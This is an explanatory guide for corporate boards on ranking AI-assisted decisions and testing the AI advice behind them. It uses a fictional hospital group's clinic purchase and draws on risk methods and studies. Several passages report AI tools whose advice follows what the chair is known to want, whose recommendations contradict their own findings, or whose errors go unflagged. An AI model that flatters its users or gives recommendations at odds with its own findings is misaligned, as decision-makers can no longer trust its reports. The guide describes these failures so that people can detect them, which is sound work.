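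It is safer to treat an answer of "don't know" as "yes" until somebody finds out, because an organisation that cannot tell whether AI wrote part of a paper has probably not checked that part for AI errors.

### Five judgements about each item

The secretary can then judge the possible harm, ideally with the finance director and someone who runs the service concerned. They need to consider how large the harm could be, who would bear it, whether the board could reverse the decision, how much the decision depends on the AI advice, and when an error would be discovered.

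Discovering an error helps mainly while the board can still change its decision. A company that finds a mistake in a valuation the day before it signs a merger can walk away, but a week later the discovery comes too late to help. An error that leads a board to reject a good proposal may never come to light.

The table applies these judgements to three items from the agenda of an invented hospital group.

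| Item | Where AI enters | Who bears the harm | Can the board reverse it? | When an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a chain of clinics | A forecast of patient numbers and a summary of the seller's contracts | The group, and staff if clinics close | Only by selling the clinics, probably at a loss | Quite possibly before signing, because lawyers and accountants also examine the deal |
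| Quarterly patient-safety report, for noting | A language model sorts incident reports and drafts the summary | Patients | It can change its policy, but some injuries are permanent | Often only after more patients come to harm |
| Renewing a laundry contract | A chatbot compares the bids | The group | Yes, at the next break clause | With the first invoices |

Decisions also differ in how much they depend on the AI. The group's bankers and lawyers will give their own views on the clinics, but the directors may have almost no regular source of information about patient safety other than the AI.

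### Putting rough numbers on them

A simple formula combines these judgements:

expected undetected loss = p × r × (1 − d) × L

Here p is the chance that the advice contains a material error. If it does, r is the chance that the outcome depends on the advice, d is the chance that someone detects the error in time, and L is the loss if nobody does.

| Item | p | r | 1 − d | L | Expected undetected loss |
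|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic purchase | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $10m | $0.2m |
| Each quarterly safety report | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $8m | $0.256m |
| Laundry contract | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $1m | $0.004m |

The four safety reports together come to about $1.02m a year, roughly five times the figure for the clinic purchase, so they rank first even though they need no vote. A board that chose what to check by the amount being spent would have focused on the clinics.

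These figures are useful for ranking decisions, but they don't predict what the group will lose. In most years an undetected error will cost it nothing, but occasionally one will cost it millions.

All twelve inputs are guesses. The easiest to improve is p, because somebody can check a sample of last year's papers against their sources. But finding no errors in a small sample proves little. If one paper in ten has a material error, a random sample of 20 will include no papers with one about 12% of the time.

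### Would different guesses change the order?

The next table changes the guesses and recalculates the top two items.

| What changes | Clinic purchase | Safety reports, per year | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.20m | $1.02m | Safety reports |
| A bad purchase would lose $30m instead of $10m | $0.60m | $1.02m | Safety reports |
| The chance of catching a safety error in time is 60% instead of 20% | $0.20m | $0.51m | Safety reports |
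| Nobody catches any error in time | $0.50m | $1.28m | Safety reports |
| For the purchase, p, r, 1 − d and L are all half as large again | $1.01m | $1.02m | Almost level |
| One error runs through all four reports and causes a single loss | $0.20m | $0.26m | Safety reports, narrowly |
| The same, with a separate 20% chance of catching it each quarter | $0.20m | $0.13m | Clinic purchase |

A large mistake in any one of the purchase guesses would not change the order. The order is much less secure if the four safety reports tend to contain the same error. They quite likely do, because staff probably use the same model and prompt every quarter. If the model leaves out night-shift incidents in March, it may well leave them out again in June.

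An error that lasts all year might also do more than $8m of harm, which would move the safety reports back up the ranking. So the reports and the purchase both deserve protection, and the group should find out how staff produce the reports before it argues about which ranks first.

The laundry contract still ranks last, because its expected loss would have to rise fiftyfold to match that of the clinic purchase. But if the group uses the same chatbot for 100 similar renewals a year, their combined expected loss is $0.4m, twice that of the clinic purchase. Small, frequent decisions are therefore worth assessing as a batch, even if managers make most of them without the board.

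### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for decades to rank possible failures. A team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and records each failure's cause, effect and any existing checks. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to a US military standard from 1949. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

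For example, the summary of a board paper might omit a condition in a loan forecast. The cause could be a prompt that didn't mention the loan, and the effect could be a budget that breaks the bank's terms. The existing check could be a finance director who reads the full paper. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and includes human and organisational conditions, such as automation bias (a form of over-reliance) and unclear escalation paths. These conditions affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure, so a board's analysis should include them too.

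Traditionally, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 means the most severe, the most frequent or the hardest to detect. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) from 1 to 1,000, and starts with the failures that have the highest RPNs.

Multiplying the scores can rank failures in the wrong order. A catastrophic failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which ranks it below one that is moderate on all three scales and scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

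The scores are only ranks, and the gaps between ranks can be any size. Suppose one failure scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which might mean a loss of $100m, a 1% chance of happening and a 5% chance of going undetected. Another scores 4 on all three, which might mean a loss of $100,000 and chances of 5% and 20%. The first failure then has an expected loss of $50,000 and the second $1,000, the reverse of the RPN order. The formula for the hospital group also multiplies, but it uses probabilities and dollars. A probability of 0.8 is twice 0.4, so the product is meaningful even if the guesses are poor.

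Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe other oddities of the RPN. It can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000. A one-point increase in severity can also raise it by very different amounts. A severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives an RPN of 192, as does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

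### What replaced the RPN in the car industry

In June 2019, AIAG (2019), an American car industry body, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists replacing the risk priority number (RPN) with "action priority" among the main changes.

A team looks up its three scores in a table, instead of multiplying them, to get a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must act or record why its existing checks are good enough. Barsalou describes two failures that both have an RPN of 120. The one that scores 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets a high priority, while the one that scores 2, 6 and 10 gets a low priority.

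Barsalou also generated 10,000 random combinations of scores. Of the 3,199 with a high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a company that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have ignored them. Real failures don't have random scores, so the share in practice could be quite different.

The new table doesn't fix every case. It gives the same low priority to the failure that scored 10, 2 and 2 and the one that scored 4, 4 and 4. It does better with severe errors that are hard to detect, which are the ones a board should worry about most. For example, it gives a high priority to a failure that scores 10, 2 and 9 and a medium priority to one that scores 6, 6 and 6, even though the first has a lower RPN (180, compared with 216).

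### Do two teams get the same answer?

The evidence from hospitals is discouraging. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes an experiment in which two teams separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team found about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were common to both. The first team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the second's to 4,518, and the teams did not agree on the top five failures.

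Two teams of pharmacists in Sri Lanka also gave the same failures very different scores in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021). One team gave writing the wrong dose or frequency on a label a risk priority number (RPN) of 36, and the other gave it 6, out of a maximum of 100. Mixing professions can widen the differences. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, a study of a cancer treatment, raters agreed less once the group included both medical physicists and radiation therapists.

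Some disagreement about which failures matter most is reasonable. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two radiotherapy centres considered what would happen if the spreadsheet that calculates treatment times became corrupted. One ranked this failure first and the other fifteenth, largely because the second centre considered it much easier to detect. The second centre may well have been right, since it checks its manual calculation a second time and measures the dose in every patient. Two boards with the same AI tool could likewise have different critical decision points because their checks differ.

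A team can also miss a common failure. Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' lists with three years of incident reports. Seven of the 22 relevant incidents were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a board should not only brainstorm but also look through its own past errors and ask people who weren't in the room.

Time is another problem. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, from eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports that small teams at a Finnish children's hospital completed eight analyses in only about 13 staff hours each, finding 59 possible failures and planning 52 corrective actions. Even so, seven of the 19 analyses that staff had proposed never happened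 because the participants lacked time.

Färlin-Helin and colleagues consider the method suitable for a children's hospital, but note that FMEA studies seldom report fewer failures afterwards. Shebl and colleagues found the mapping more convincing than the scores, because both teams' maps matched what a researcher saw on the wards. That is a reason for a board to list its decisions and advice paths first, then use the full method for only the top few items. Two people could rank those items separately and spend their meeting on the ones they ranked very differently.

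Boards should also be careful about copying a cut-off from elsewhere. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of work in children's hospitals, includes studies that set the cut-off for a high RPN at 65, 150 or 212.5. The studies did not all use the same scales, so a cut-off from one may mean little in another.

### What impact-assessment standards can add

Organisations can also use published guides such as ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), an international standard that covers effects on individuals, groups and society. It includes guidance on when to carry out an assessment, how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and how to identify the people affected. Setting thresholds in advance would help boards too, because directors would then be less likely to dismiss an item as unimportant just because they are short of time.

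The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" comes closest to a decision inventory. According to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, it includes documenting the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, good or bad. The evidence can come from past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team that built or introduced the system. These sources are useful for choosing p and L, which a secretary might otherwise make up alone.

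Canada's federal government has a more mechanical method, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. If those measures earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score puts the system into one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The assessment is mandatory for the automated systems that the government's directive covers, including systems that only support an official's decision.

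The Canadian questions about duration and reversibility fit a board's needs well. But only one of the 65 risk questions, worth up to 8 points, falls under the heading "decision", while questions about data are worth up to 55. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. A department that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found problems. A board should instead assume the worst plausible answer until it has a better one.

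All three guides assess an AI system, but the board needs to rank decisions. The difference matters most for general tools. The hospital group might use one chatbot to compare laundry bids and to summarise safety incidents, and an overall rating would not show that a mistake in the safety summary matters far more. An existing impact assessment can still save the secretary work, because it should describe the system's data, its limits and the people it affects.

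### Harm that is hard to price

The $8m for a faulty safety report could cover compensation, extra treatment and fines, but it omits what an injured patient loses, the loss to people who never sue, and the harm to patients who stop trusting the hospital and delay treatment. If L includes only the group's own costs, the ranking will place decisions whose failure would hurt the group above those whose failure would hurt other people.

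One solution is to leave L out and describe the harm in words. The rest of the formula then gives the chance that an undetected error affects the outcome, which is 2% for the clinic purchase and 3.2% for one safety report. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in four reports is about 12%. The board can then compare "a 2% chance of overpaying for some clinics" with "a one-in-eight chance each year of missing a danger to patients".

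Directors may disagree about how to weigh those two sentences, and it is better for them to disagree openly than for the secretary to settle the question by choosing a dollar value. The description should state who would suffer, roughly how many people, and whether they could recover. NIST includes harm to communities, society and the environment as well as to individuals and organisations, so its list is useful for checking how a decision might harm people outside the organisation. A housing association that closes an estate office might save money by every measure in its accounts while its oldest tenants lose the only place where they can get help in person.

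### Rare catastrophic losses

Expected loss can also make a disaster look unimportant. Suppose a consultant uses AI to draft a yearly review of emergency power, which the hospital board notes. The review might omit that all the backup generators at one hospital depend on a single fuel pump. If such an omission has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leading to a $500m loss, the expected loss is $50,000, a quarter of the figure for the clinic purchase. But a $500m loss equals fifty failed clinic purchases at once, and the group might not survive it.

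The 1 in 10,000 estimate is also close to a guess, because no hospital group has enough experience of such events to distinguish that chance from 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000 and the review ranks above the clinics.

The car industry's table doesn't solve this problem, because it gives low priority to every failure with an occurrence score of 1, even one with the maximum scores for severity and detection. That is reasonable if a score of 1 means the failure practically cannot happen. But a board that used a score of 1 to mean "very unlikely" would give low priority to the disasters it most needed to consider.

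In an example about a dangerous AI system, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a catastrophic failure with a low but non-zero chance as extremely critical, and worth significant investment in further analysis and prevention. Multiplying severity and occurrence ranks would not give that result, since a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2 make 20, while two middling scores of 5 make 25. The priority has to come from a judgement that some losses are unacceptable even if they are unlikely.

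A board can apply that judgement with a separate rule that puts an item on the list of critical decision points, whatever its expected loss, if an undetected error could kill people, close the organisation or cause other irreparable harm. The rule needs a limit, because almost any decision in a hospital could lead to a death. Whoever proposes an item should be able to describe, in two or three sentences, a believable route from a particular error in the advice to the disaster. The generator review qualifies, because a missing sentence about a fuel pump could leave a ward without power. The laundry contract probably doesn't qualify, unless the supplier also washes the surgical gowns.

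## Which claims and assumptions does a given decision depend on?

The clinic purchase came near the top of the hospital group's ranking, so the board wants to check the paper on it properly. The paper contains hundreds of figures and statements, and most could be wrong without affecting the vote. The directors need to find the critical assumptions, which are those that would change the decision if they were false. Some are figures in the paper, and others are premises nobody has written down.

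### How wrong can the forecast be?

A switching value is the value one input would have to reach to change the decision. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option.

The clinics cost $20m, and the paper forecasts net cash of $3.4m a year for ten years. The group discounts future cash at 8% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less. At that rate, $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.71 today, a figure known as the annuity factor. The net present value is what the purchase adds in today's money:

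net present value = $3.4m × 6.71 − $20m ≈ $2.8m

The purchase stops being worthwhile when this reaches zero, which happens at:

$20m ÷ 6.71 ≈ $2.98m a year

The decision therefore changes if cash is more than about 12% below the forecast. The same calculation works for the other inputs if you change them one at a time.

| Input | In the paper | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash per year | $3.4m | $2.98m |
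| Price, including any repairs | $20m | $22.8m |
| Years of cash | 10 | A little over 8 |
| Discount rate | 8% | About 11% |

The contract will fix the price, and the group chooses its own discount rate. The yearly cash flow is much less certain and depends mainly on the patient forecast that an AI system supplied. The directors should therefore have someone check that forecast before anything else in the paper.

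The margin for error in patient numbers is even smaller than 12%. Suppose the clinics take $12m a year from patients, spend $3.6m on costs that rise and fall with patient numbers, and spend $5m on fixed rent and salaries. A 5% fall in patients then cuts yearly cash from $3.4m to $2.98m, enough to change the decision.

Two problems can also overturn the decision together even if neither would alone. If cash is 7% below forecast, the purchase is still worth $1.2m. If the buildings need $1.5m of repairs, it is still worth $1.3m. If both happen, the group loses about $0.3m.

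The UK government also tells officials to use the average error in their past forecasts to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. If the group's earlier purchases brought in 15% less cash than forecast, the same correction would show this one making a loss, even if nobody had found a specific mistake in the forecast.

Switching values can also help directors compare options. If extending the group's own outpatient department would be worth $1.5m, buying the clinics stops being the better choice once their cash falls 6% short. Switching values also help directors weigh benefits that have no price. If the clinics generate $2.8m of cash a year, the purchase loses about $1.2m, and the directors can ask whether shorter waits for local patients are worth that much.

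However, a switching value covers only the inputs in the calculation, and this calculation doesn't include the possibility that a doctor resigns. The next four methods help people find what the spreadsheet leaves out.

### The key assumptions check

US intelligence agencies teach analysts a set of "structured analytic techniques", and used them much more after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as a way to cope with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. One of them, according to the online guide *Key Assumptions Check*, is most useful at the start of a project, or when a group has worked on an issue long enough to form a fixed view. It has four steps:

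1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and when it might not be.
4. Keep the premises that the conclusion really needs, and note what information would undermine them.

For the clinics, the conclusion is that they will earn enough to justify the $20m price. That depends on the doctors who attract the patients staying after the sale. It also depends on the AI system having counted patients rather than appointments, which may be what the seller's records list. Somebody can settle the second point this week by calling the seller. The check is especially good at finding premises about the present like this one, which people can miss when they are imagining future disasters.

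Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a government foresight unit, reports that workshop groups easily list many assumptions but struggle to identify the central ones. The switching value, the point at which a change in an assumption would reverse the decision, helps identify them. The purchase still makes sense if a doctor leaves and takes 3% of the patients, but not if the doctor takes 10%.

There is little evidence on how well the check works. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques improved analysis. The few existing studies covered other techniques and gave mixed results. In some, appointing a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already preferred. In a small sample of intelligence reports that Artner and colleagues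 reviewed, those that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This is mildly encouraging, but more careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques.

### Assumption-based planning

The research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, but *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argues that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. Planners using the method start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions that could make it fail if they turned out to be false.

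Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book, describes five steps. The planners first list the plan's assumptions. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan's success rests heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them false. For each of these, they define:

- signposts, which are events that would show the assumption is failing
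- shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold
- hedging actions, which prepare for its failure

Suppose one insurer sends the clinics a fifth of their patients, and its contract expires after three years. If the insurer leaves then, the purchase turns from a $2.8m gain into a loss of about $4.1m. So the assumption that the insurer will stay is load-bearing, and also vulnerable if the insurer has begun to open its own clinics. A signpost would be the insurer applying for a licence nearby. The group could shape the outcome by negotiating a longer contract before it buys, and hedge by making part of the price depend on renewal.

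A key assumptions check might also find the assumption about the insurer. But assumption-based planning adds a date when that assumption could fail, a warning sign to watch for and a response. It can also reveal assumptions that the plan itself creates. For example, if the group borrows the $20m at a variable rate, it has to make a new assumption about interest rates.

Dewar says a typical exercise finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed that the company should consider a downturn. The market fell before it had finished doing so.

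The case shows that outsiders can find such an assumption, but not that finding it improved the company's results. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that a planning method can't be proven to work in the short term. They consider their method a success because planners found it useful, which is a weak test, especially when the method's developers apply it.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the exercise for teams whose members were reluctant to criticise a plan. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including impolitic ones. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all,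 and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of his examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

The premortem is the best of the four methods for bringing out doubts that people have but do not want to raise. The chair of the hospital group could announce that it is 2029 and the group has just sold the clinics at a loss. One director might write that the group's own specialists refused to send patients there, and another that the chief executive wanted a big purchase before retiring. Neither reason is likely to appear in a list of business assumptions.

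The premortem also has the best experimental evidence, though that evidence is weaker than the technique's popularity suggests. Klein cites 1989 research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the research counted the reasons people gave but did not assess their quality.

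Two later experiments that Collins describes are more useful. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In the other, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The premortem teams found more risks that experts rated both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams, and were better at finding the rare, serious problems that had surprised the planners of the real project.

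*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants made sports predictions, set health goals or solved word puzzles. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. It did not make them more likely to act to improve their results. Participants worked alone on personal tasks, so a board may behave differently. Still, the chair could sensibly ask each director for at least one reason for the imagined failure that the board could do something about.

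### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly for this reason. In STPA, a controller is any person, group or machine that directs something and receives information about it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to them.
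3. For each action, consider how it could cause harm: if nobody takes it when needed, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. Work out what could lead the controller to make that mistake, such as missing, wrong or late information.

Suppose the contract lets the hospital group withdraw from the purchase until 31 March. The board is the controller, and it could cause harm by failing to withdraw when it should. The AI forecast uses data up to December. In February, a large family practice starts sending its patients elsewhere, and the manager responsible reports this on schedule in the April board pack.

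The forecast was sound when staff produced it, the manager followed the timetable, and the directors read their papers, but the group still ended up with clinics it should not have bought. A key assumptions check in January could have confirmed that the practice was sending patients. Analysts using STPA would also ask how the board would learn of a change before its last chance to act. A phone call to the practice on 30 March may be enough.

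Engineers have used STPA mostly on technical systems such as aircraft and cars, and nobody seems to have tested it on board decisions. A full analysis is a lot of work, but a board would probably get most of the benefit from a rough diagram of one decision, with a date next to each piece of information.

### Asking when the rule failed

Organisations also make decisions using rules of thumb, often without recording their limits. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a way to identify these limits. They argue that an AI system usually receives only the written rule, while experienced staff also remember cases where the rule failed.

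Their method, O-I-B-A-R, is named after its five stages: open, is, but, action and result. Someone states a judgement and where it applies, then gives a condition under which it holds. The crucial next step is to ask for a concrete case in which the judgement failed. Just stating the opposite of the judgement doesn't count, because it adds no information. The group compares the success with the failure to find what changed, and turns that into a question to answer before acting. The result of the action may then confirm the judgement, move its threshold or reveal another factor.

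The hospital group's forecast might use the rule that clinics keep 95% of their patients after a sale. When asked for a case where the rule failed, a regional manager remembers a clinic that lost a third of its patients when its founder retired. The group then needs to find out whether the founders of these clinics will stay, and for how long. If nobody can remember a failure, Li and Zhao suggest narrowing the rule until somebody can, because a rule without known exceptions may be little more than a slogan.

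They also calculate how little a run of uneventful cases proves. If T cases in a row reveal no new factor, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one will is:

1 − 0.05^(1/T)

After 20 cases, this is still about 14%. The formula works only if the cases are independent, conditions stay the same and people report honestly. Honest reporting may be the hardest to get, because people named in the record may hide failures, which would make the rule look more reliable than it is.

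The proposal, which dates from August 2026, sets out five hypotheses and a design for a first study, but reports no results and no tests on real decisions. Its software check confirms only that the format can distinguish a known exception from a case where someone still needs to find out a fact. A board can reasonably try it anyway, because asking for a failure takes almost no effort.

### Can the AI list its own assumptions?

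A director could save time by asking the AI system what its patient forecast depends on. The system will usually give a plausible list, but the items on it may not be the ones that affected the forecast.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this with forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. They had a model forecast each event many times. They defined a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They then compared these cruxes with the ones a model had predicted in advance.

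The two lists had little in common. For one game, a predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while the actual forecasts differed over how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. The lists overlapped less than they did after the researchers pooled all the cruxes and reassigned them at random. Random reassignment is a demanding standard because it makes the two lists interchangeable, so falling short of it isn't quite the same as doing worse than guessing. Still, the result shows that a list made in advance is a poor substitute for examining the forecasts.

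For the Frontier question and the other non-sports events, the predicting model had only the text of the question, so it lacked the online evidence later used in the forecasts. Missing evidence doesn't explain its errors on the basketball games, where it had the same scouting reports that were used in the forecasts. The models were older or smaller than today's best, which might do better.

Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many. In the basketball games, comparing two forecasts typically revealed 4 distinct cruxes, and comparing nine revealed 28. A director could therefore have staff run the patient forecast several times in separate conversations and see where the answers differ.

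If every run assumes that the founders will stay, comparing the runs will show no disagreement about it, and by Reber and colleagues' definition the premise is not a crux. Yet the purchase could fail if the founders leave. A list of assumptions from the same system may omit the founders for the same reason the forecast did, since both come from the same training and usually the same documents. Sadi and colleagues' models likewise rarely mentioned the assumptions they had used to fill gaps in a question.

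Self-review catches some mistakes. In *SIMMER* (2026), a test of AI-written plans, asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise and revise their own plans cut failures by more than 40%. It barely helped weaker models, and made some worse. Having the two models simulate the consequences of each step worked better, removing about 70% of the failures that would have surfaced only later in a plan. So asking "what happens after each step of this purchase?" is probably better than asking "what are you assuming?" But the test measured whether plans could be carried out, and a workable plan to buy the clinics could still be a bad investment.

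People are not much better at seeing their own blind spots. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied more than half of the national risk analysts in one European country. After 40 minutes of training, the analysts showed less confirmation bias but still rated themselves as less biased than the average person.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Li and Zhao suggest that AI should propose counterexamples and questions, while people take responsibility for the claims and check that any past failures really happened. The directors should write their own list of assumptions before they read the AI's, so that they don't overlook whatever it left out. Dewar recommends then showing the list to a newcomer with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because newcomers often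 add something obvious. For example, a family doctor who works near the clinics may already know that one of the founders is about to retire.

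## How can a board test its map and protect the points it marks?

The hospital group's map now ranks its critical decision points and shows where AI enters each one and which assumptions matter most. But the ranking depends on guesses, such as the secretary's guess that people would catch only 20% of the material errors in a patient-safety report. A few inexpensive tests can replace some of these guesses with measurements.

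### Planting errors in an old board pack

The secretary takes last year's board pack and adds deliberate errors. One error might change a three-month pilot to a three-year one, and another might put a figure in thousands into a column of units. Many should be omissions, since AI summaries now seem to omit facts more often than they invent them.

The tool and the readers need separate tests. To test the tool, the secretary puts a vital condition deep inside a long paper and checks whether the summary includes it. To test the readers, the secretary gives directors a summary without the condition, attaches the full paper and counts how many notice the omission. Some papers should contain no planted errors, because otherwise a reader who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Directors should know that these tests happen. The secretary should use only old packs, so no planted error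 can reach a real vote.

Suppose the secretary plants 20 errors in old safety reports and the readers catch 11. The detection rate is then 55% instead of the guessed 20%, which lowers the expected loss on the four reports from $1.02m a year to about $0.58m.

The same test gives a rough count of the real errors. If the readers also find six real errors that nobody had noticed, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those six are about 55% of the total. The reports contained about 11 real errors, and about five are still there. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because people read more carefully during a test and real errors are often less obvious than invented ones.

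### What 30 clean results prove

Suppose the tool's summaries include all 30 of the hidden conditions. The tool may still miss some in future. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would get through 30 trials without a miss about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The 95% upper limit on the miss rate p comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives almost the same answer. After n trials with no misses, the upper limit is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 trials. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 trials, more than most boards will run. The limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Thirty trials with altered figures, for example, don't measure how often omissions get missed.

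Small tests are much better at exposing a bad tool. If a tool misses 30% of conditions, ten trials will reveal at least one miss 97% of the time.

### Reversing the question

Staff can also check whether the advice depends on how they ask for it. For the clinic purchase, they could write one prompt in which the chair hopes to buy and another in which the chair hopes to walk away. They should list "buy" first in half of the runs and second in the others.

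Each version needs several runs, because answers vary by chance. Suppose the tool recommends buying in all five runs with the keen chair and in one of five with the reluctant chair. If the chair's wish had no effect, a gap that wide would appear only about 5% of the time. The directors should then ignore the recommendation and go back to the evidence.

A tool with a strong default preference will pass this test, because it gives everyone the same advice. To catch that, staff need some cases where the right answer is clearly no.

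### Replaying old decisions

Old decisions can supply test cases. Staff give the tool the original papers and compare its advice with what happened. The mix of cases matters because a tool that approved everything would score 65% if 65% of the old proposals deserved approval, as Seck (2026) points out in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*.

The model may have learned the outcomes in training, so it is safer to use decisions that never became public and that the board made after the model's training data ends. Staff should also turn off web search and disconnect the company's document store, where later minutes may reveal the result. Before the test, they can ask the tool what happened to the project without giving it the papers. If it answers correctly, they should not use that case, though a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about the outcome.

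Outcomes can also be misleading, since a sensible purchase may fail because of a pandemic. It is fairer to check whether the tool's summary included the fact that later proved decisive, provided the papers contained it.

### Keeping a log

A log should cover near misses as well as failures. Each entry should record the type of fault, what revealed it, the prompt and the version of the tool. *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations* (Dotto, 2026), a report for the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, also recommends incident reports and version control for prompts.

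The secretary should also record how many papers people checked, because four errors in 20 papers is much worse than four in 200. A rise in entries soon after the log begins probably means people have started to report mistakes.

### Can a system flag its own doubtful cases?

A tool could reduce silent errors by flagging answers for human review when they might be wrong. In April 2026 Seck, an independent researcher, published a small test of Cognitive Core, a system built to do this. The 11 test cases were appeals by patients whose insurers had refused to authorise treatment. In each case, the system could overturn the refusal, uphold it, split the decision, or send the case back if the refusal notice was defective.

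Cognitive Core divides its reasoning into steps, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against the rules and challenging the draft answer. A final step determines whether a person must review the result before it takes effect. Seck compared Cognitive Core with two simpler methods that used the same files and rules. ReAct produced the whole decision from one prompt, while Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan first.

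| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as reported | 10 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Right answers, counted case by case | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Silent errors, as reported | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Silent errors, counted case by case | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The counts differ because each of Seck's totals leaves out one error that appears in the detailed results. The order of the three systems stays the same.

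In one case, the two simpler methods correctly found that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, then overturned the refusal anyway. Their prompts stated that upholding a refusal was as valid as overturning it, but this neutral wording was not enough to remove the lean towards approval. Boards should look out for this kind of error, which a director can catch by checking that the recommendation follows from the findings.

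Cognitive Core's lack of silent errors is weak evidence that it flags its mistakes reliably. As Seck describes them, neither of the simpler prompts included an instruction to flag doubtful cases, so any error made with them would be silent. Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases for a person, and it was wrong on only two of those. Holding seven cases at random would include both errors 38% of the time. Zero silent errors in 11 cases is also compatible with a true rate as high as 24%.

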